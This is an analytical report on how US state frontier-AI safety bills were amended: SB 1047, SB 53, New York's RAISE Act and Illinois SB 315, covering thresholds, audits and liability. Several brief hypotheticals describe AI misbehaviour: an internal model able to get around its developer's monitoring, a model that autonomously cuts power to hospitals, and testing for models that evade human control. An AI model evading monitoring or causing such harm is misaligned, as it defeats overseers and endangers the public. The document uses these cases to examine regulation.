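The introduced bill let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for any violation, but allowed an injunction, a court order to act or stop acting, only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The August version reversed this by requiring actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety for penalties but not for injunctions. Calvin noted that California courts already grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

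The amendment greatly narrowed the bill's remedies but did not narrow the risks it covered. If a developer had released a covered model without writing a protocol and nothing went wrong, it would have faced a penalty under the introduced text. Under the final text it probably would have faced none, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the omission threatened irreparable injury. This went further than Anthropic had asked, because Anthropic would have let the state act before any harm occurred against a developer that failed to publish or implement a protocol.

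**The state agency.** The bill as introduced created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' certifications, issue safety standards and advise the attorney general on violations. Anthropic wanted the division removed, arguing that an inexperienced agency with a vague mandate could harm developers and startups. Wiener removed it but moved three of its functions to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computation threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. He kept a supervisory board and expanded it from five members to nine.

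The amendments eliminated the Division, which would have been a specialist state regulator. Instead of sending it their protocols, developers had to publish redacted copies, as Anthropic had also proposed. The amendments also made the rules for auditors binding rather than advisory. In June the privacy committee had planned to require audits from 2028, but the final text required them every year from 2026.

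**False statements.** The original bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic asked Wiener to remove perjury and criminal penalties, and the California Chamber of Commerce had also complained of potential criminal liability. The final bill asked instead for a signed "statement of compliance." It also prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but only if they already violated another state law, so the clause added little. SB 1047 itself set no civil penalty for a developer's lie that caused neither harm nor imminent danger. Anthropic had wanted honesty to be one of the few requirements the state could enforce in advance, so here too the bill ended up weaker than Anthropic's letter proposed. These changes did not affect the list of harms the bill covered.

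Two less prominent amendments did change which harms counted. One required that a model cause or "materially" enable a harm, which excluded trivial contributions. The other broadened coverage by limiting the exemption for public information to what an "ordinary person" could reasonably find. Calvin explained that if a model synthesised obscure virology papers into a usable weapon, the result would count as a critical harm. The "ordinary person" wording settles the case of the 40 scattered papers more clearly than SB 53's "substantially similar form". Legislators rejected Anthropic's requests to delete the residual clause, which it called a "vague catch-all", and to exclude military and intelligence operations.

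### Who was still opposed

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed the company among the supporters, which somewhat overstated its support. The Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and the newspaper's editorial board supported the bill more clearly. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) did too, calling it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Mowshowitz, who had been dismayed in June, concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill was the best light-touch one anyone was going to get.

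The amendments won over few of the bill's opponents. On the same day that Anthropic sent its letter, OpenAI sent one opposing the bill and arguing for a federal framework. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported, and Google also raised concerns.

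Trade associations had focused on liability and burden from the start. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" (CalChamber, 2024). By June, it objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses of their models.

This had some merit. A developer remained responsible for its model until someone else had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computation that made a model covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee safety through that much fine-tuning. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while the company's guidance implied that fine-tuning on about 200,000, or one 65-millionth as many, could begin to change a model's behaviour. The change to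 reasonable care made this responsibility less onerous, because a developer only had to take sensible steps against dangerous modifications instead of giving assurance about every one.

### Testing the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His message did not mention liability. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticized the bill for focusing on large models without accounting for how people used them. He also warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" and wrote that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

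The governor's complaint about the bill's focus on large models is an argument for a broader bill, which almost none of SB 1047's industry opponents wanted. The introduced text would have covered a cheaper model that performed as well as a large one, but in June Wiener removed that provision and added the $100 million condition. The amendment reassured small developers but left the bill more open to the governor's criticism. The original wording would not have fully satisfied him, since it still missed small, specialised systems such as the one that designed chemical weapons.

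The objection about use is closer to what industry had argued. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Regulating by setting makes sense when a company puts a model in charge of a power station, but it works badly for biological weapons, because someone trying to make one could seek a model's help through an ordinary chatbot account. Mowshowitz also argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that restrictions on use are hard to enforce once a developer has released an unsafe model.

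The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency to revise the computation thresholds every year from 2027 in light of technical developments and scientific literature. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million figure, so it could not have extended the law to cheap but dangerous models.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models. This is another reason to doubt how much the size of the models mattered to him. Perhaps he would accept a narrow scope once the duties were lighter. If so, the burden on developers mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

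### Lessons for the next bill

The episode showed supporters the risk of making concessions one at a time. They gave up the performance test, the Division and most penalties that could apply before harm occurred, but the bill still failed because of an objection that none of these concessions addressed. For SB 53, they started from the report of the governor's own working group and left out the prohibition on release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

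Developers had reason to conclude that specific requests worked better than general opposition. In 2024, Anthropic failed to get SB 1047 amended to remove the residual clause, exclude national security operations or extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. SB 53 has no residual clause, exempts lawful federal activity and gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. The trade associations TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce may have drawn the same conclusion, since they opposed SB 1047 outright but negotiated over SB 53. The veto had not settled the issue, since Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

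## How was SB 53 narrowed before it became law?

The bill that Senator Wiener introduced in February 2025 was "largely a whistleblower protection bill", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). It also contained CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that would give academics and start-ups access to expensive chips. Some safety advocates were disappointed that it had none of SB 1047's reporting or auditing duties. The Senate passed this text without opposition in May, before the transparency duties were added, so the vote is not evidence of support for those duties.

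Wiener added those duties after the governor's working group published its final report on 17 June. Newsom had asked the group for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, which he had found missing from SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, but MultiState found the draft report's principles surprisingly close to that bill's final version. The group endorsed no particular legislation but recommended that developers disclose more about risks and report accidents, that outsiders assess the models, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

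Wiener announced the expanded bill on 9 July in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Large developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol (renamed a frontier AI framework in the September text), publish a report on each new model, and tell the Attorney General about serious incidents. Wiener said this would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. He ended one social media message with "No liability". A developer could face a penalty for failing to disclose, but unlike SB 1047, the bill did not make it liable for harm that its model caused.

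### What the Assembly committee added in July

The Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on 16 July, and Wiener agreed to amendments that mostly strengthened it. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the committee approved it 9–0 despite renewed industry objections.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and added annual independent audits from 2030. It also required developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide when a model has become dangerous, and to say whether a new model had crossed them. Companies were already using such thresholds. The committee cited documents in which Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI wrote that its models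 were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The committee reasoned that if developers published their thresholds, outside experts could test the same models and check the results.

Another amendment made developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they controlled. SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability.

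One of the July amendments narrowed the bill to spare start-ups. The text of 8 July covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. The committee added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue, a figure it took from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July. Legislators raised the minimum to $500 million in September, less than two months after it was added.

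### The July and September texts compared

Most of the narrowing happened on the Assembly floor in early September, in at least two steps. According to the floor analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 2 September text already had the $500 million threshold but still let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered. Wiener's amendments of 5 September removed that power.

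The committee said the changes responded to "opposition concerns". At a second hearing on 11 September, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final round of changes came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Both accounts could be true, since the governor's staff may have been passing on what companies had told them.

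The table compares the text as the committee amended it in July with the text of 5 September.

| Effect | Provision | July text | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Developers with full duties | Over $100 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue, affiliates included |
| Narrower scope | Models | All of a large developer's foundation models, unless it explains why one is safe to exclude | Only models above 10^26 operations |
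| Narrower scope | Cyberattacks | Those that a model conducts or assists | Those that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
| Narrower scope | Events that count together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Narrower scope | Exemptions | None | Four, including public information and lawful federal activity |
| Harder to update | Changes to coverage | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
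| Lighter duties | Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Lighter duties | Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Lighter duties | Safety protocol or framework | "Specific detail" | The developer's general approach |
| Lighter duties | Local regulation of frontier models | Allowed | Pre-empted |
| Wider or firmer | Casualty threshold | More than 100 on 8 July, then more than 50 | More than 50 |
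| Wider or firmer | Smaller developers of frontier models | No duties | Baseline duties |
| Wider or firmer | Review of the framework | No fixed interval | At least once a year |

The September amendments also cut the maximum penalty, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause injury or death.

### Harms that dropped out

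The July text's definition of catastrophic risk required the harm to pass the casualty or damage threshold and to involve a "dangerous capability", a term defined separately by a list of four capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology associations complained that the overlapping terms were confusing. In September Wiener merged the list into the definition of catastrophic risk.

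The merger also changed the wording. The July list included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human supervision. That would have covered the gang's closely supervised attack on a payment network, which falls outside the September definition. Amendments between July and September 2025 therefore created this gap, which is the hardest to defend in the final law.

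The associations had objected specifically to the word "assist", arguing that ordinary software can already assist in a cyberattack and that people have long used computers and the internet for ransomware attacks that injure people and cost money. This is a fair point about marginal risk, but legislators could have addressed it with a smaller change. The weapons clause covers only "expert-level" assistance, and the same qualifier would have excluded routine help with hacking without requiring the model to act alone.

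Two other changes narrowed the list of harms. Legislators removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" after the associations called it inconsistent with "single incident". The July text would clearly have covered the year-long fraud against 4 million people, which is a scheme, but it is arguable whether the final wording does. In the 8 July text, the crimes clause covered any "serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson and kidnapping. The September version lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

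The restriction to models above 10^26 operations matters because large developers also release smaller models. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The July text would have required the company's protocol to address that model, since the company could hardly claim that the model posed no material risk. The September text does not require this. The associations had objected to making developers justify each exclusion, but they had also argued in the same letter that smaller models can be more dangerous than large ones.

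Several of the new exemptions match requests in that letter, in which the associations asked legislators to leave out publicly available information, federal operations and immaterial contributions. They also asked legislators to exclude blackmail and theft by deception, but the final definition still covers both.

### Audits and internal use

The July text would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030. The auditor would have had access to all relevant materials and would have assessed whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine that, but not whether the models were safe. The Attorney General would have received a high-level summary.

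In July the committee had argued strongly for independent audits. It wrote that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams, and that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without independent oversight. It chose 2030 as the start date because there were few qualified auditors and the auditing industry needed time to grow. The working group had called third-party risk assessment "essential", although it mainly meant outsiders testing the models, which goes further than checking compliance.

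Deleting the audit requirement had no immediate effect, since the first audit was more than four years away. But it removed most of the verification called for by the working group's motto, "trust but verify". Under the final text, a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk. It must also state in its report on each new model how far third parties were involved, but it can comply by reporting that none were. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation looked even weaker without the audits.

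The amendments also reduced what the public can learn about the risks of models that developers use internally. Reports on new models cover only those that a developer releases, so a separate provision covered internal use. The July version required developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The September version instead requires them to send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to staff who need the information. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

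If a developer used an unreleased model for AI research and found that it could get around the company's monitoring, the July text would have let anyone read the assessment on the company's website, except for redactions for trade secrets or security. Under the final law, a few state employees receive a summary instead. The timetable is firmer, because summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, whereas the July text let the developer choose its own. The associations still objected, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them.

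They had more success in reducing the detail developers must publish. In July they compared a detailed public account of a developer's security to a bank posting the location of its cameras online, and asked legislators to accept a high-level summary in the "model cards" that companies already publish. The September text is almost exactly what they asked for. It no longer requires developers to give their reasons for releasing a model, or to say how long outside testers had access and what they were forbidden to disclose. Without those details about testing, readers cannot easily tell a thorough outside evaluation from a hurried one.

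### What moved the other way

The lower casualty threshold was the most visible gain for safety advocates. A nerve-agent attack that killed 15 people and seriously injured 60 would not have met the threshold in the 8 July version but would meet the one in the final law. The practical effect is probably small, though, because developers assess risks in advance, and a model that can help someone make a weapon capable of killing 51 people can usually help make one that kills 101.

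The baseline duties changed more. Each version of the bill treated smaller developers of frontier models differently, as these three invented companies show. All three have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | 8 July | After the July committee | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | None | Baseline duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Baseline duties |
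| $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The September text therefore added duties for the smallest company and reduced them for the middle one. It also started counting affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory with $20 million in sales and a parent company with $50 billion would have been exempt under the July text but has full duties under the final law.

A smaller developer's report on a new model must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these items concerns catastrophic risk, so Wiener described the bill too favorably when he told the committee that smaller developers would have to disclose "basic high level safety details". If the $50 million company's tests showed that its model could help make a pathogen, it could publish a complete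 report without mentioning the results. It still could not make materially false statements about the danger, and it would have to report critical safety incidents.

### Company size or model risk?

The higher revenue threshold did not satisfy the trade associations. In a joint letter on the September text, which the committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They wrote that a small company can build a model as capable as a large company's, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example.

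In support, they could quote the governor's own expert working group, which had described generic developer-level thresholds as "generally undesirable" and had also cited DeepSeek. The group warned that such thresholds might miss small developers of powerful models and catch large companies in other industries that were only exploring AI.

SB 53 largely avoids catching companies in other industries because it combines a revenue threshold with a computation threshold. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. But the law does risk missing small developers, because revenue is a poor guide to what a company can afford or how dangerous its model is. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale could train a frontier model and would have only the baseline duties.

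DeepSeek is a weaker example against the revenue test than it seems, because SB 53 would have missed the model underlying its R1 even without that test. By the company's published figures, that model used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. The usual estimate of its training computation is 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's computation threshold. DeepSeek is better evidence against that threshold, which the associations had also criticized in July. They quoted the working group's view that computation may work best as an "initial filter" to find developers who deserve a closer look.

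Wiener defended the revenue test as fair. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, worried that dangerous actors with less than $500 million in revenue would be "under the radar". According to CalMatters, Wiener replied that he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, because smaller companies have fewer resources. He said they would all still have some level of obligation, and that training a model of this size is so expensive that only a limited number of laboratories do it.

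The expense of training a frontier model weakens the case for a revenue test. The Secure AI Project and its allies had already argued that the 8 July text, which had no such test, would "impose no burden on smaller companies", because only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more would reach 10^26 operations. If that was right, the computation threshold already protected start-ups, and the revenue threshold mainly exempted the few start-ups that had trained a frontier model anyway.

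Anthropic joined the committee's list of supporters between July and September. It wrote that the exemptions suited smaller companies because they "are less likely to develop powerful models". That may be true of small companies in general, but the dispute was about those that had already developed a powerful model. Anthropic's argument about burden was more persuasive. It pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published safety policies or took similar approaches, so the law would mostly hold them to existing practice. A start-up might have to create such policies and practices from scratch.

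Crude thresholds also have practical advantages. Under the July text, the Attorney General was to prefer definitions that were simple, that a developer could apply before training, and that outsiders could verify. Computation meets those criteria fairly well, and last year's revenue is easy to establish. A test based on a model's capabilities would be closer to the danger, but a developer might not know that the law applied until the model was finished. The associations suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for capabilities. That might eventually solve the problem, but in 2025 legislators had no agreed benchmark to use.

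The same associations wanted lighter duties for the developers the bill did cover, with at least 60 days to correct violations, enforcement only against material failures, and fewer disclosures. In July they had urged a focus on risk "so as to not capture all big foundational models", so their preferred test would have exempted some large models as well as covering small ones. This is a reason to be cautious about their alternative to the revenue test, but it does not refute their criticism of that test, since the working group had reached the same conclusion independently.

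In its July letter, the Chamber of Progress criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

The concessions won over few opponents. The three associations thanked Wiener for the changes but kept their position of "oppose unless amended", while the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association joined the outright opponents. Even so, the committee approved the bill again by 12 to 1, and the full Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 on 12 September, according to LegiScan.

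### Who can change the thresholds

A poorly chosen threshold does less damage if someone can correct it quickly. The working group had urged policymakers to make sure they could update the numbers and, if necessary, replace the measures.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could have redefined "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but only to cover "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. To cover a small company with a dangerous model, the Attorney General would have had to propose legislation. The Attorney General could, however, have lowered the compute threshold as training became more efficient. For example, if a wealthy company's model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2028 matched one that had needed 10^26 in 2025, a lower threshold could have included it.

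The associations objected that the Attorney General lacked expertise in the subject and that the Legislature should decide who must obey a law. The final text leaves that decision to the Legislature and requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, after consulting academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The department's remit is wider than the Attorney General's would have been, because it covers the definition of a frontier model as well as that of a large developer, and the department may recommend criteria based on capabilities. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, so any change it recommends will need a new bill, a majority in both houses and the governor's signature.

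## What did New York and Illinois change when they followed California?

More than three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill. It then agreed with Governor Hochul to replace most of that bill with California's wording. Illinois started from the same wording in May 2026 and added an annual independent audit, which California had deleted the previous September. All three states now define catastrophic risk in the same way, so they differ mostly in what they require developers to do about it.

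### The RAISE Act that the legislature passed

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as both houses passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

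The act's casualty threshold was about twice SB 53's, but the act covered many more crimes than SB 53's four and had no "single incident" condition. It would almost certainly have covered the model that cheats 4 million people out of $500 each over a year, a case that is only arguable under the definition the three states now share. Because gross negligence was enough, it might also have covered the hospital group's drug-dosing model if the error had killed 120 patients instead of 60. Like SB 53, it would not have covered the gang's closely supervised attack on a payment network. Evading human control did not qualify on its own, although developers had to test for it.

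"Deploying" a model included using it inside the company, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. So a developer that found its model too dangerous to sell could not have used it to run its own data centres.

The act also covered a different set of companies, those that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), that test would have reached companies with a lot of investment and few sales, as well as Chinese developers, whose revenue is generally lower. The act also counted some models made by distillation, which is training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. The 2026 text counts such a model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

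The old text was narrower in one respect because, like SB 1047, it covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computation also cost more than $100 million. The 2026 amendment dropped the cost condition.

### Who removed the audits?

The bill that passed did not require audits, though two sources say it did. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the bill required audits and protected whistleblowers until the 2026 amendments removed both duties. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the duties that legislators had approved.

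The New York State Legislature reprints a bill after each amendment and adds a letter to its number. The RAISE Act went through three prints. The first print and the second, the "A" print, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and protected employees who reported a danger. The third, the "B" print, has neither provision. Plural Policy's *A 6453* (2025) dates the "B" print to 9 June 2025, and Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) records that both houses passed the bill three days later.

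Legislators therefore removed the audit requirement themselves, six months before the bill reached the governor. Cooley probably worked from an earlier print, since it describes a large developer as one that has spent more than $5 million on a single model, a condition found in the first two prints but not the third. The bill's opponents also cited an earlier version. A coalition letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, objected to the audits in section 1421(4), but in the version that passed, that subdivision covers incident reports.

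The table compares three stages of the act. The last column follows the Assembly's version of the chapter amendment, the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Provision | As introduced, 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualty threshold | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Harm done by another person | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if it passes a three-part test | No separate test |
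| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Duty to put appropriate safeguards in place | Yes | Yes | No, beyond the developer's own framework |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
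| Distilled models | All that derive from a frontier model | Those costing over $5 million | Only those above 10^26 operations |
| Main recipient of reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The June print, which is the text that passed, contained other concessions. It dropped a requirement that a company write a safety protocol before training the model that would make it a large developer. It also dropped a rule that let courts look past a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid liability.

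### Harm done by someone else

A model cannot release a virus without a person's help, so a law on AI-assisted weapons has to settle when a developer is responsible for what that person does. The first two prints of the bill had a fairly broad rule, which counted the harm if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely".

The version that passed was much harder to satisfy. A harm inflicted by another person counted only if all three of these conditions held:

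- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, better security or a safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

Suppose a novice uses a model's unpublished protocol to make a virus that kills 400 people. The developer's activities were probably a substantial factor, because its model devised the protocol. The developer could also have prevented the deaths if better training would have made the model refuse. The second condition is harder to apply. If the developer had estimated a 2% chance of such an attack each year, the attack was foreseeable, but it was not probable in the ordinary sense of the word. A court might have read "probable consequence" more loosely, to mean a consequence likely enough that a sensible company would guard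 against it, but nobody can say which reading a court would have adopted.

This matters because almost all catastrophic misuse is improbable. A 2% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people amounts to 2,000 expected deaths a year, but on the strict reading the act would not have covered that risk. The ban on dangerous deployment had the same weakness because it used the same definition of critical harm. It would have worked best against models that commit crimes by themselves, with no human acting between the developer and the victim.

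The 2026 amendment removed the three-part test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the replacement as a broad standard, shared by California and New York, under which the developer's activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm. The governor's rewrite therefore weakened the duties but broadened the definition in the area where most experts expect misuse to be worst. The novice's virus now clearly counts as a catastrophic risk, though the law does not require the developer to keep the model off the market because of it.

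### What the governor wanted and what legislators kept

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December 2025. City & State reported that her opening proposal was "nearly verbatim" SB 53 and that she at first treated it as her best offer, but legislators refused to retreat that far from their bill. They reached a deal, and she signed the bill on 19 December.

New York legislators won back the June text's requirement that developers report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, among other provisions. California's SB 53 allows 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is not yet certain.

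The second gain was in the wording of the frontier AI framework requirement. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. New York's version requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. These small edits matter, and Californian trade associations had fought hard in 2025 to remove a requirement for "specific detail", successfully. The sentence "we consult experts before releasing high-risk models" probably describes an approach, but it would be much harder to defend as a detailed account of how the company handles the decision.

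The third was a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. The office can make rules to implement the act, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks or share more information after an incident. A large developer also needs the office's agreement to report on the risks of internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself.

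The office can require companies to disclose more, but its rules have to implement the act, and nothing in the act forbids the release of a dangerous model, so a rule that brought the ban back would be hard to justify. The office also can't change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, because they are in the statute and only the legislature can amend it.

The amended act does contain one prohibition on deployment, but it doesn't depend on whether the model is safe. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts, and paid its share of the office's costs.

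Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Bores, told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". In December 2025 that claim was defensible on reporting, detail and rule-making. But unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, a serious omission in a law that relies on companies to report their own problems. Bores claimed more modestly that the deal had moved beyond SB 53 and shown that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

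### What dropping the ban cost

The hypothetical company from the first section has $90 million in revenue and spent $150 million on computation to train its model. According to the company's own tests, the model could cut power to a city's hospitals without human direction, and a blackout could kill several hundred people. Under the June text, the company could not have released the model if a court considered the risk unreasonable, and the attorney general could have asked for an injunction.

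Under the amended act, the company can release the model after publishing the same basic report that SB 53 requires of smaller developers. The report doesn't have to mention the test results, because the company's revenue is too low. If the company earned $2 billion a year, it would have to summarise the results and follow a framework that it writes itself. It could still release the model unless that framework prohibited it.

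The amendment also removed duties to "implement appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk and to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. In the closest remaining provision, a statement of legislative intent, the legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" but does not require it.

Hochul had a point when she complained about a lack of specificity. The act did not define "unreasonable" and, unlike the final version of SB 1047, did not list factors for a court to weigh. A developer that estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would have had little idea whether it could proceed. Enforcing the ban also depended on the attorney general finding out about the danger, but the act did not require developers to send test results to the state.

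These reasons support writing the ban more carefully, perhaps by borrowing SB 1047's factors, more than they support deleting it. A responsible developer would probably hold back the hospital model under either version of the law. The ban mattered for developers with a lax framework or none, and those are the developers a disclosure law affects least.

### How Illinois brought the audit back

SB 315 was introduced in January 2025 to make technical changes to the state's law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. It did not mention AI until Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment on 11 May 2026 that replaced the whole text with an AI safety law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill had co-sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the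 House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after the amendment was filed. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

Representative Daniel Didech, who carried SB 315 in the Illinois House, had already proposed audits of large frontier developers. His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined them with rules to protect children from chatbots.

The audit clause in Edly-Allen's first text came almost word for word from the clause that New York's legislators had deleted in June 2025, including the 90 days that a newly qualifying company has to comply and the auditor's "detailed assessment" of its internal controls. Eight days after her first text, she filed a second amendment that rewrote much of the clause. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's text of 11 May with the enacted law.

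| Audit provision | 11 May 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| First year of audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence, including experience with experts in frontier model safety |
| Auditor's independence | "Independent", without further rules | No financial interest on either side, and no payment that depends on the result |
| What the report must disclose | Any noncompliance the auditor identifies | Material deviations, with an explanation |
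| Auditor's methods and conflicts of interest | No duty to disclose | Part of the report |
| What the public receives | Redacted report | Redacted report and a summary, within 30 days |
| What state officials can see on request | Everything except what federal law protects | A report that may omit trade secrets and security details |

The rewrite made the auditor more credible but let developers withhold more of the report from the attorney general. Under the May text, the attorney general could have read nearly everything the auditor wrote. Under the final law, a developer may redact the attorney general's copy on the same grounds as the public one. Another clause exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" state officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the act does not require developers to provide them.

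Under the Illinois General Assembly's text of 19 May, a company that had trained a model would no longer count as its developer once an unaffiliated person had modified it. Californian trade associations had asked for something similar in 2025. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May without this provision, so a company may still have to consider what other people could do to its model.

Illinois also kept New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statements, and it added whistleblower protections, which New York's act lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that Illinois bars local governments from regulating frontier models, as SB 53 does.

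### What the auditor checks

The auditor reports on whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, publish a report on each new model, send summaries of internal risks to the state, and avoid materially false statements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

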